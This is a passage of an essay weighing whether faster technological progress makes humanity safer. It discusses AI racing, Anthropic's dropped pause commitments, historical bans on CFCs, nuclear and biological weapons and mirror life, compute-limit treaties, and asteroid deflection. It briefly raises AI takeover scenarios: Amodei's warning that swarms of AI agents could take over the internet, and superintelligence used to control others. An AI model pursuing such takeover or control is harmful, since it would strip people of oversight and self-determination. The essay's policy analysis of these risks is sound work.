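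On the second assumption, Abiri argues that good rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage innovation, as environmental standards did for electric cars. His evidence is weaker here because much of the research concerns environmental rules. A rule that made AI developers wait for safety tests would also slow them down. On the third assumption, he argues that deregulation would help enemies too. If models spread within months, a country that removes safeguards against designing biological weapons also removes them for whoever gets the models next.

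The racers' best reply is that, although racing is dangerous, a lead can give a careful country time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, whereas two countries running neck and neck could not. But a country that is two months ahead has at most two months for this, and its leaders have to be willing to use them, even though the fear that made them race would give them a reason to keep going.

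A country can also protect a lead without developing AI faster, by guarding its models against theft or restricting exports of advanced chips. The export controls Amodei proposes would slow a rival down, although the rival might respond by investing more.

### Anthropic as a test case

Anthropic has tried for longer than most companies to both build frontier AI and make it safe. It wrote in 2023 that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries rather than years or decades, but that it had to prepare for the future it expected. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research. The company said it waited to offer Claude to the public until the gap between Claude and publicly available models was smaller.

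The 2023 document also described when Anthropic would change course. If AI safety turned out to be practically unsolvable, the company would collect the evidence, warn the world and help direct efforts towards preventing dangerous AI. It planned to promise publicly that it would develop models beyond certain levels of ability only if it could meet safety standards. Such a promise answers an obvious objection to building AI to study it, because it sets a point at which the company has to stop.

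In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It reasoned that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with its goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

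This reasoning has some force. If the next company is three months behind, a pause by the leader delays the most advanced AI by about three months at most. But a leader influences how fast the others go, by showing them what is possible and giving them a competitor to catch. The change also weakens the original case for building frontier models. If Anthropic found a serious danger and its rivals carried on, it would now have a reason, by its own argument, to carry on too.

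In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's current policy has a separate threshold for when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Four days earlier, Cotra had written that the company seemed to have crossed it already.

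Signers of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark and Steven Pinker. The signers complained that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

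Anthropic's main answer, already in its published arguments, is that somebody will build this AI and that the world is safer if careful people are among the leaders. The company can also point out that it let METR see internal data that few companies show anyone, even though it hid much of that data from the public. Neither point addresses the signers' complaint, which is about speed. A company could stay close enough to the frontier to study powerful models without trying to be the first to build AI that improves itself.

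Amodei himself published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development, days after an employee resigned over safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that he wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that he warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

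His call is consistent with the February decision, since he wants everyone to slow down together rather than Anthropic alone. But it is hard to reconcile with the hope that faster AI progress will produce the necessary safety research by itself. If safety needs time to catch up, it is behind at the current pace, and Anthropic's plan depends on competing companies and governments agreeing to wait.

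## Can a dangerous technology be held back instead?

The worldwide slowdown that Amodei wants would work only if rivals held back together. Advocates of acceleration usually answer that they won't, because somebody always builds what people know how to build. If they are right, restraint only affects who gets a technology first, and better defences are the one remedy left. Their claim can be checked against history, because governments, companies and scientists have already tried to hold back several technologies. Bostrom thought a general halt was hopeless and favoured avoiding only especially dangerous work, so the closest comparisons are bans on single technologies.

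### The safe refrigerant

According to the reference publisher EBSCO, household refrigerators in 1930 contained ammonia, sulfur dioxide or methyl chloride, which could poison people if a pipe leaked. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) solved this problem because they did not burn or poison anyone, as their inventor, Thomas Midgley, demonstrated to the American Chemical Society that year. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, foams and spray cans.

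CFCs hardly react with anything. This makes them safe indoors, but it also lets them survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that one chlorine atom could destroy as many as 100,000 molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The history *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013) says the switch to CFCs "seemed a good idea at the time" and that it really was one.

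The first restrictions on CFCs were partial. About 70 percent of the world's CFCs went into spray cans, and the United States banned most of these sprays in 1978. But production had been growing by 10 percent a year. Even if every country had given up CFC sprays at once, growth at that rate in other uses would have returned production to its old level in under thirteen years. American regulators discussed a total ban but took no action, partly because adequate substitutes were hard to find, according to EBSCO. Until 1987, manufacturers argued that the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer lacked evidence and that any alternative would be flammable, toxic and expensive.

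Meanwhile, instruments in Antarctica had begun to record very low ozone levels each spring. Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey at first assumed that his equipment was faulty. His team published the finding in May 1985. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments ended production in rich countries by 1996 and in the rest of the world by 2010, apart from some exempt uses. Rich countries also paid into a fund to help poorer ones convert their factories. World production of CFCs fell from about a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s to almost nothing.

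The ban and the new technology depended on each other. Governments were unwilling to ban CFCs while they saw no other way to keep food cold. But chemical companies had little reason to develop alternatives while CFCs were cheap and legal, because customers did not pay for the damage to the ozone layer. ACHR News, a trade paper, describes a chemical engineer named Minor whose employer reassigned her to look for better coolants in 1989, two years after the treaty. Once companies had to switch, many switched faster than the treaty required, and often at a lower cost than industry or government had predicted.

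The main substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments added the Kigali Amendment to reduce their use, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5 degrees of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). People had replaced a toxic gas with one that destroyed ozone, then replaced that with one that warmed the climate, and each correction needed both new chemistry and a new rule.

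### Is the ozone layer recovering?

In simulations where production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3 to 5 percent a year instead of being phased out under the Montreal Protocol, nearly two thirds of the world's ozone layer was gone by 2065, and people in Washington could get sunburnt in five minutes. In November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of these substances.

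The last full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next assessment is due at the end of 2026. The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence about the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes the size of the latest hole to unusual winds, and quotes an estimate that it would have been one to two million square miles larger with as much chlorine and bromine in the air as in 2000.

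Cheating and a loophole have also weakened the treaty. In 2018, scientists discovered that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery became public. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that continued emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year would have delayed the hole's recovery by well over a decade.

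The loophole legally lets companies use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw material for other products. The treaty's negotiators allowed this because they believed that only 0.5 percent would escape, but scientists now put the figure at about 3.6 percent. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimated that this leakage would delay recovery from 2066 to 2073, according to Winn (2026) in *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years*. Scientists could find both problems because the gases spread through air that anyone can sample. But in November 2026, governments failed to agree on new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

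### Nuclear weapons spread slowly

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there would be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they could receive help with civilian nuclear energy, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. The treaty is only part of the reason that nine countries have nuclear weapons rather than the twenty Kennedy feared. He was warning about what countries might do, and many of them never wanted an expensive weapon that could provoke their neighbours. Others relied on American protection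 instead. When South Korea and Taiwan explored building a bomb in the 1970s, the United States threatened to withdraw its support, and both backed down. This pressure had time to work because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are difficult to make.

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons failed where a government was determined to build them. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

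Chadwick remembered the bomb as "inevitable". He was right that some country would build one, but most countries that could have followed did not. That is a great success if the danger grows with the number of owners. Such restraint would offer little protection against a technology that could destroy civilisation even if it had only one owner.

### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers doubted that such weapons were militarily useful, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but does not give inspectors the right to check that countries comply.

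The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which presented itself as a maker of medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

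Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. They were not, but without inspections he had no way to find out. A ban that nobody can check may fail even when both countries would prefer to obey it.

Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of honest companies. The objection has some merit, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much of the same equipment. The convention still has some effect. No government now openly claims a right to biological weapons, and most governments probably don't have any. The convention seems to have worked on countries that saw little use for such weapons, but it did not stop the country that invested most in them.

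### Mirror life

Many biological molecules have a "handedness", like gloves. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) explains that natural DNA is right-handed and natural proteins are left-handed, and that scientists can already make mirror-image versions of both. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, an organism built entirely from such molecules. In December 2024, an international group of scientists warned in *Science* against making one. Some of them had worked towards mirror life themselves before deciding against it.

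They fear that immune systems would have trouble recognising a mirror bacterium, and that the predators and most of the medicines that kill ordinary bacteria would not kill it. It would have less food it could digest, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* points out that its population might grow anyway with few natural enemies, and that somebody could engineer it to live on more common nutrients.

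The group also considered defences. Doctors might treat patients with drugs designed for mirror bacteria, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal. Another idea is to release mirror phages, viruses that would attack the bacteria. The group concludes in its technical report, quoted by Hanks, that phages might limit the bacteria's numbers but have "little realistic prospect" of preventing large and irreversible harm. If that is correct, mirror bacteria come close to Bostrom's black ball, and developing protective technology first would not be enough.

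Institutions have largely accepted the warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for regulation. In February 2026, the World Health Organization explained how mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that secrecy would not work because the materials and skills exist around the world. It calls for the United States to approach China early and warns that an agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

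The dispute is mostly about which research to restrict. Many experts think mirror bacteria are at least a decade away, so early limits could hinder useful research to prevent something that may never be possible. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would make these molecules easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. The 2024 group supports work on the molecules and wants a discussion about tools such as the mirror ribosome.

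The scientists who signed the warning do not believe that anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. This is only modest evidence that restraint works, because it is easy to give up something that nobody can do yet. But it counts against the idea that scientists always pursue whatever looks possible.

### What restraint depends on

| Technology | Who can make it? | Can outsiders see it? | Scarce input | Substitute | Gain from breaking the ban |
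|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | A small number of chemical companies at first | Yes, in the air | None | Other coolants | Small |
| Nuclear weapons | Governments | Partly, through inspections and satellites | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | An ally's protection | Large for some governments |
| Biological weapons | Most countries with a drug industry | Hardly | None | Other weapons | Small for most governments |
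| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Yes, while scientists publish their work | Expertise, for now | Mirror molecules | Small |
| Advanced AI | A few companies, with others months behind | Data centres, but not research methods | Advanced chips | Narrower AI, for some purposes | Possibly enormous |

Every ban faced at least one difficulty. The materials for CFCs were common, but companies could sell substitutes and monitors could detect cheating. Some governments strongly want nuclear weapons, but the scarce materials slow them down and make large programmes harder to hide. The Soviet biological weapons programme had no scarce materials to slow it down or make it harder to hide.

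A technology is also easier to hold back before businesses depend on it. Fear for the ozone layer helped persuade the US House of Representatives to stop funding an American supersonic airliner before airlines had built their business around it. CFCs and the other chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls were much harder to phase out because they had about 240 uses between them.

### Could governments hold back advanced AI?

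Like nuclear weapons, AI requires a scarce input. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest patterns on them. The largest data centres also use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide.

Voluntary restraint has achieved little so far. In March 2023, an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and none of the leading ones did. In October 2025, a statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers.

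More detailed plans rely on governments. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Inspectors would track chips and check their use, and governments would forbid research that could undermine the limits. Buterin's hardware pause has similar aims, as does the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. No treaty yet limits how capable an AI system may become.

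A limit on computing power weakens over time. MacAskill reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling about threefold each year, as researchers find better methods. At that rate, if a treaty allowed one hundredth of the computing power that a dangerous model would need today, somebody could train the model within the limit after a little over four years. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, the limit would last more than eleven years. Governments could instead keep lowering the limit, but then inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computers.

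Occasional inspections would not be enough either. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance each year of discovering a secret project, they have an 89 percent chance of catching one that takes ten years, as a nuclear programme might, but only about a 5 percent chance of catching a training run that takes three months. The plans therefore depend on monitoring chips continuously.

### The case that restraint would fail

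A government that secretly built superintelligence while everybody else waited might come to dominate the world, whereas somebody who secretly made CFC-11 could only sell slightly cheaper foam. Narrower AI systems could supply many of the medical and scientific benefits that people hope for, but they wouldn't satisfy a ruler who wants that kind of power. Cheating could also be harder to detect, since a better training method leaves no trace in the air, as CFC-11 does, and a thief can copy a finished model.

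A ban on superintelligence might lead to somebody reckless building it first, because the most careful people are also the most likely to obey. For example, the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons after the United States gave up its own. Anthropic used a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not.

This argument is strong against stopping alone, but it doesn't show that building first is safer. Suppose a careful developer's superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a reckless developer's carries 20 percent. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 20 percent. If it builds first and the reckless one follows anyway, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent. Building first lowers the risk only if the careful developer then stops the reckless one or reduces the risk from the reckless one's system to below about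 11 percent. Anyone who uses the argument has to explain how it would do that, and the most obvious method, using superintelligence to control everybody else, is one of the dangers Buterin wants to avoid.

Faster progress would also leave less time to negotiate. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, as MacAskill thinks it might, thirteen years of progress would take about sixteen months, but diplomats would not negotiate ten times as fast. He cites Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis and believed the Americans would have chosen a course "filled with far more risks" if they had had only 24 hours to decide. An agreement to slow AI down would therefore have to be in place before the fastest progress begins.

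The Montreal Protocol began with a few dozen signers and a promise to halve CFC production, and governments strengthened it as substitutes improved. An agreement on AI could also start small, between the United States and China, and cover only the largest training runs. But it would have less room for error. Years of illegal CFC-11 production delayed the ozone layer's recovery, but the layer could still heal. A single undetected project to build superintelligence might cause the catastrophe that the agreement was meant to prevent.

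## When does the argument prove too much?

An argument proves too much when its reasoning would also support a conclusion that the people making it reject. Suppose somebody says a herbal medicine must be safe because it is natural. Arsenic is natural too, so being natural isn't enough to make something safe. The medicine may still be safe, but its defender needs a reason that doesn't also apply to arsenic.

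People who want to speed technology up and people who want to hold it back both tend to state general rules while thinking of one technology. Applying such a rule to a different technology often shows what the rule is missing.

### Engineered pathogens in place of AI

The numbered argument, applied to AI, is that somebody will build dangerous systems whatever we do, that only work on more powerful AI can show how to make it safe, and that faster development brings this knowledge sooner. If we replace "AI" with "engineered pathogens", the same argument implies that laboratories should create deadlier germs as fast as they can. Hardly anybody accepts that conclusion. Even the virologists who altered H5N1 influenza defended only a few experiments under special precautions.

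A defender of the AI argument therefore has to reject some part of the pathogen version. They could argue, for example, that engineered pathogens aren't coming anyway, because treaties and difficult laboratory work hold them back. But advanced AI could be held back too, since it depends on scarce chips and enormous data centres, which are easier to monitor than a vaccine factory. The defender can reply that governments have more to gain from AI and so are more likely to cheat. That difference makes AI harder to stop, but it doesn't make hurrying safer.

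The defender has a better reply, which is that protection doesn't require making the pathogen. Air filters and respirators work against germs that nobody has created yet. But the defender then has to explain why AI safety is different. Some safety research needs powerful models, but researchers can be given access to existing ones without companies hurrying to build the next.

The defender could also say that faster work on pathogens would produce weapons sooner than vaccines. The AI argument would then need evidence that acceleration helps safety research more than it helps capability research, and nobody has produced any.

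The most convincing reply is that AI is useful and a deadly germ is not. AI might design vaccines, find software flaws and cure diseases. This reply passes the test, but it changes the argument. If AI's benefits are supposed to be worth some danger, the argument resembles Bostrom's surgery and is no longer that technology makes people safer. If AI is supposed to protect people from other dangers, anyone defending the argument has to show that AI removes more risk than it adds.

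The version about rivals has already misled people who worked on pathogens. Ken Alibek of the Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, wrongly believed that the Americans had such a programme too.

### Precaution can prove too much as well

A strict precautionary rule, which bars every innovation until there is evidence that it is safe, would have stopped Edward Jenner, because he could get that evidence only by vaccinating somebody. If regulators had demanded ten years of follow-up for the Covid-19 vaccines, the public would still be waiting for them, and even by the lowest estimate, more than a million additional people would have died.

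The rule also counts against restraint. Giving up a whole field of research is itself an untested policy, and nobody can prove beforehand that it won't deprive people of something they later need to survive.

Bans can also stop the wrong people. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* gives the example of enriching uranium with lasers, a cheap method that could produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Companies such as General Electric and Hitachi would obey a ban, while North Korea or Iran might ignore it.

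A more limited rule avoids the first of these problems by basing the decision on how bad the worst outcome could be and whether anyone could stop it. A vaccine that goes wrong in a trial harms some of the volunteers, and the doctors can end the trial, but a contagious pathogen that escapes from a laboratory infects people who never volunteered, and nobody can undo the release. Someone can therefore support vaccine trials and oppose experiments that make viruses more contagious. People who favour speed can fix their own rule in the same way, by saying which technologies they mean and why.

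### Steps that don't follow

A common mistake is to conclude that all technology should advance faster because one particular defence needs new technology. Protection from asteroids needs telescopes and spacecraft, but faster gene synthesis doesn't help with it.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* tries to justify the step by arguing that acceleration is a form of differential development, because it brings distant inventions forward by more years than near ones. This is correct, since doubling the speed of progress halves the gap between a weapon and its antidote. But the weapon still comes first, and money spent on the antidote alone could shorten the gap without bringing the weapon forward.

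The essay also describes an urn with only two balls. One is a technology that destroys civilisation, and the other is its antidote. If people draw at random, they have a 50 percent chance of extinction. If they never draw, they stagnate until some natural disaster kills them. The essay argues for drawing, because a 50 percent chance of an endless future is worth more than a certain but limited one.

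The same calculation would justify almost any gamble. If the chance of survival were one in a million, it would still favour drawing, provided the future on offer was more than a million times as long as the stagnant one. Few people who favour progress would accept a 99.9999 percent chance of extinction on those terms. The example also leaves out the option most critics of acceleration prefer, which is to look for the antidote first.

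Another mistake is to assume that progress will solve the next problem in time because it has solved others. Marc Andreessen's list of solved problems includes starvation, darkness and pandemics. None of these could kill everyone while people looked for a remedy, so humanity survived even though some remedies took centuries. Suppose a new danger carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe each year until somebody finds a defence. If that takes forty years, the chance of a catastrophe in the meantime is 55 percent.

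People also go wrong when they treat both a disaster and the absence of one as evidence for faster technological progress. They say a year without a disaster shows that the warnings were exaggerated, and a disaster shows how badly the world needs better defences. Suppose an enthusiast is 60 percent confident that faster progress makes people safer and thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a serious accident next year. If a year without an accident would raise his confidence to 65 percent, an accident has to lower it to about 48 percent, because the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, must equal his confidence today. If he expects both outcomes to raise his confidence, he should already be more confident than he is.

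It can still be reasonable to recommend speed whatever happens, if speed is the better policy after both a quiet year and an accident. But then neither the quiet year nor the accident supports the recommendation. Pessimists make the same mistake when they treat every accident as confirmation of their view and every quiet year as a lull before disaster.

### Looking back on a history that did not end

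Lists of past successes have another weakness. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has died of a heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because he would have found some centenarians even if it were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have had good evidence. A list of technologies that people once feared and now use safely is like the group of centenarians, because whoever compiled it chose technologies for having turned out well.

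Some philosophers think that this problem, called survivorship bias, affects the whole of history. Nobody can look back on a past in which humanity died out. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate risks from the historical record will therefore underestimate the deadliest ones.

Their simplest model has a single possible catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. Let P be the chance that it happens in a given period, and Q the chance that humanity survives if it does. Among the worlds that still have observers, the share with an eruption in their past is

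PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose P is 50 percent and Q is 10 percent. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 have an eruption, and observers survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with observers, of which only 50, or about 9 percent, have had an eruption. The true chance is 5.5 times as high as survivors would estimate from their records. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and his colleagues conclude that history gives no basis for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

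They expect the bias to matter most for hazards that could have wiped out our ancestors and that scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth, such as supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and asteroid impacts. Astronomers can partly avoid the bias for asteroid impacts by counting asteroids instead of craters.

Thomas thinks the argument overlooks half of the evidence. Survivors' records do understate the danger on a dangerous planet, but a dangerous planet is also unlikely to have survivors. An example with two kinds of planet shows how these effects cancel out. In each period, the chance of an eruption is 50 percent on one kind and 10 percent on the other. On both, an eruption kills everyone nine times out of ten.

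| | Eruption chance 50% | Eruption chance 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Still inhabited after ten periods | 25 | 3,894 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 10 | 387 |

Suppose you live on one of these planets and find traces of one eruption in ten periods. About 39 percent of survivors on the dangerous planets have such a record, compared with 10 percent on the safer ones. But so few people survive on the dangerous planets that you are still almost forty times as likely to live on a safer one. The observed rate of one in ten is therefore a good guide.

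The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* illustrates the point with two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. Your survival is evidence that you hold the safer gun, which gives you a reason to keep it for a second round. People who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while people who switch survive both about once in 1,000. According to the essay, the anthropic shadow appears only if there are many inhabited planets and you compare yourself solely with observers at the same point in their planet's history, and that comparison is arbitrary.

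Thomas acknowledges that the answer depends on the still contested question of whether people should trust known chances in the usual way when the outcome affects how many people ever exist. But the objection about missing evidence is strong, and a case for caution shouldn't rest on the anthropic shadow.

A past without catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk from new technology. Humanity has survived 77 years since 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. If the risk had been 5 percent a year, the chance of surviving this long would have been only 2 percent, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. But the chance would have been 46 percent at a yearly risk of 1 percent, and 93 percent at 0.1 percent. Survival is only twice as likely under the lower of these two estimates, although they differ tenfold.

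An invention that doesn't exist yet has no record. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well. Speaking as an expert in explosives, Leahy predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, but his experience was with chemical explosives.

### Asteroids that people could steer

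Asteroids are the best example of a danger that only technology can remove, but that doesn't mean people should develop the defence as soon as they can. Sagan and Ostro (1994) warned in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* that any method of turning an asteroid away from the Earth could also turn one towards it.

By one estimate, an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe, about 1.5 kilometres across, hits the Earth roughly once in 500,000 years. If it killed 1.5 billion people, that would average 3,000 deaths a year, compared with 3 million from tobacco when the estimate was made.

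A deflection system makes people safer only if

m < s × n

where n is the yearly chance of a natural impact, s is the share of impacts that the system would prevent, and m is the yearly chance that somebody uses it to cause an impact just as bad. With n at 1 in 500,000 and s at 90 percent, a yearly chance of misuse of about 1 in 560,000 would cancel the whole benefit. If ten countries had such systems, each would have to keep its own chance below about 1 in 5.6 million a year. Sagan and Ostro thought the real chance of misuse was unknown but "probably much higher" than the natural risk. They pointed out that Hitler had ordered the destruction of Germany in 1945, and that such people sometimes rule modern states.

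They had also found a candidate, an asteroid called 1991 OA, which will pass close enough in 2070 for nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons to steer it into the Earth. Astronomers then knew of only about 100 asteroids a kilometre or more across, which would give an attacker such an opportunity about once a century. If all 2,000 or so were catalogued, an attacker might have to wait only a few years.

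Sagan and Ostro nevertheless supported the catalogue, which they expected to cost $300 million, because it would probably give decades of warning. They proposed to build a deflection system only after astronomers found an asteroid on a collision course. Waiting would reduce safety by almost nothing, and later technology would probably be cheaper and less dangerous. They accepted that this plan works badly for comets from the outer solar system, which may give only a few months' warning and make up as much as a quarter of the serious hazard.

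Skeptic's *An Uneasy Alliance Over* recounts a story Sagan told about the same kind of mistake. The people of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily, drained a marsh to improve their health. The marsh had also kept their enemies out, and without it the city fell.

### What detection and DART changed

Better detection has weakened the case for keeping a deflection system ready. In an article written before 2020, Scientific American forecast that astronomers would soon have found 98 percent of about 4,000 large objects near the Earth. If none of those is on a collision course, only 2 percent of the risk remains. Sagan and Ostro's estimate would then fall to one impact in 25 million years.

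| What astronomers know | Chance of misuse that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing about most large asteroids | 1 in 500,000 a year |
| The paths of 98%, none of which will hit | 1 in 25 million a year |
| That one asteroid has a 1% chance of hitting | 1 in 100 over the whole operation |

The table assumes a system that never fails, so the real limits are lower. They are lowest in the middle row, because a system can't deflect an asteroid that nobody has seen. Once astronomers find a threatening one, the benefit of deflection becomes thousands of times larger, and building the system is clearly worthwhile.

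In September 2022, NASA tested deflection for the first time by deliberately crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one and poses no threat to the Earth. Greenwood (2026), in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission*, reports that the impact changed Dimorphos’s orbital period, which had been 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 32 minutes. So people can now move a small asteroid by hitting it with a spacecraft, a non-nuclear method that Sagan and Ostro had set aside as too weak or too far off. But an asteroid 1.5 kilometres across would have about a thousand times the mass of Dimorphos at the same density.

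The test also suggests that aiming an asteroid at the Earth is harder than deflecting one away from it. Before a European spacecraft photographed Dimorphos in 2026, scientists disagreed about whether DART had left a crater, changed the asteroid's shape or done neither. ESA's *Hera’s asteroid shows its crater face* (2026) describes a whole side flattened into a crater. A defender can tolerate some uncertainty about the effect of a push because nearly every new path misses the Earth, while an attacker needs one of the few paths that hit it.

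*Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, uses this difference to argue that Sagan exaggerated the danger. The longer version, *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (an SSSB is a small solar system body, such as an asteroid), adds that an asteroid would take months or longer to arrive, giving other countries time to push it away. Anyone able to move a large asteroid could also get cheaper and faster weapons.

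These are good reasons to think misuse is unlikely. They also matter to the calculation because m should include only the danger that the technology adds. Someone who would otherwise have released a pathogen may not add much danger by using an asteroid instead. But Founders Pledge gives no figure for the chance of misuse, which could be unlikely and still far more probable than 1 in 25 million a year. Because the natural risk is so small and warning times are so long, Sagan and Ostro's advice to look first and build later still seems right for large asteroids.

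Their reasoning would prove too much if somebody used it against every defence that could be misused. It depends on the natural risk being tiny and on having decades of warning. Influenza pandemics come several times a century and give a few weeks' warning at best, so many people would die if we waited to develop vaccine technology.

### Conditions for the argument

Anyone who recommends faster technology as the answer to a particular danger should show that all five conditions hold. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about 33 percent. The remedy also depends on which condition fails.

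1. **The defence can exist.** Nobody knows how to protect wild plants and animals from mirror bacteria, for example. If no defence is possible, people have to prevent the danger from arising.
2. **It arrives first,** or soon enough afterwards for people to survive the gap. If it doesn't, they need to delay the danger or bring that particular defence forward.
3. **People deploy it.** A software repair protects only those who install it. If deployment is the obstacle, money for delivery and maintenance will do more good than further invention.
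4. **It adds less danger than it removes,** counting accidents, misuse and any help it gives to attackers. If it adds more, people can do the harmless part of the work and postpone the rest, as Sagan and Ostro proposed.
5. **Targeted work would not produce it just as well.** General progress has a good claim when nobody can tell in advance which research will matter, as with the early work on messenger RNA. When people already know what they need, such as cleaner indoor air, they can pay for it directly without speeding up everything else.
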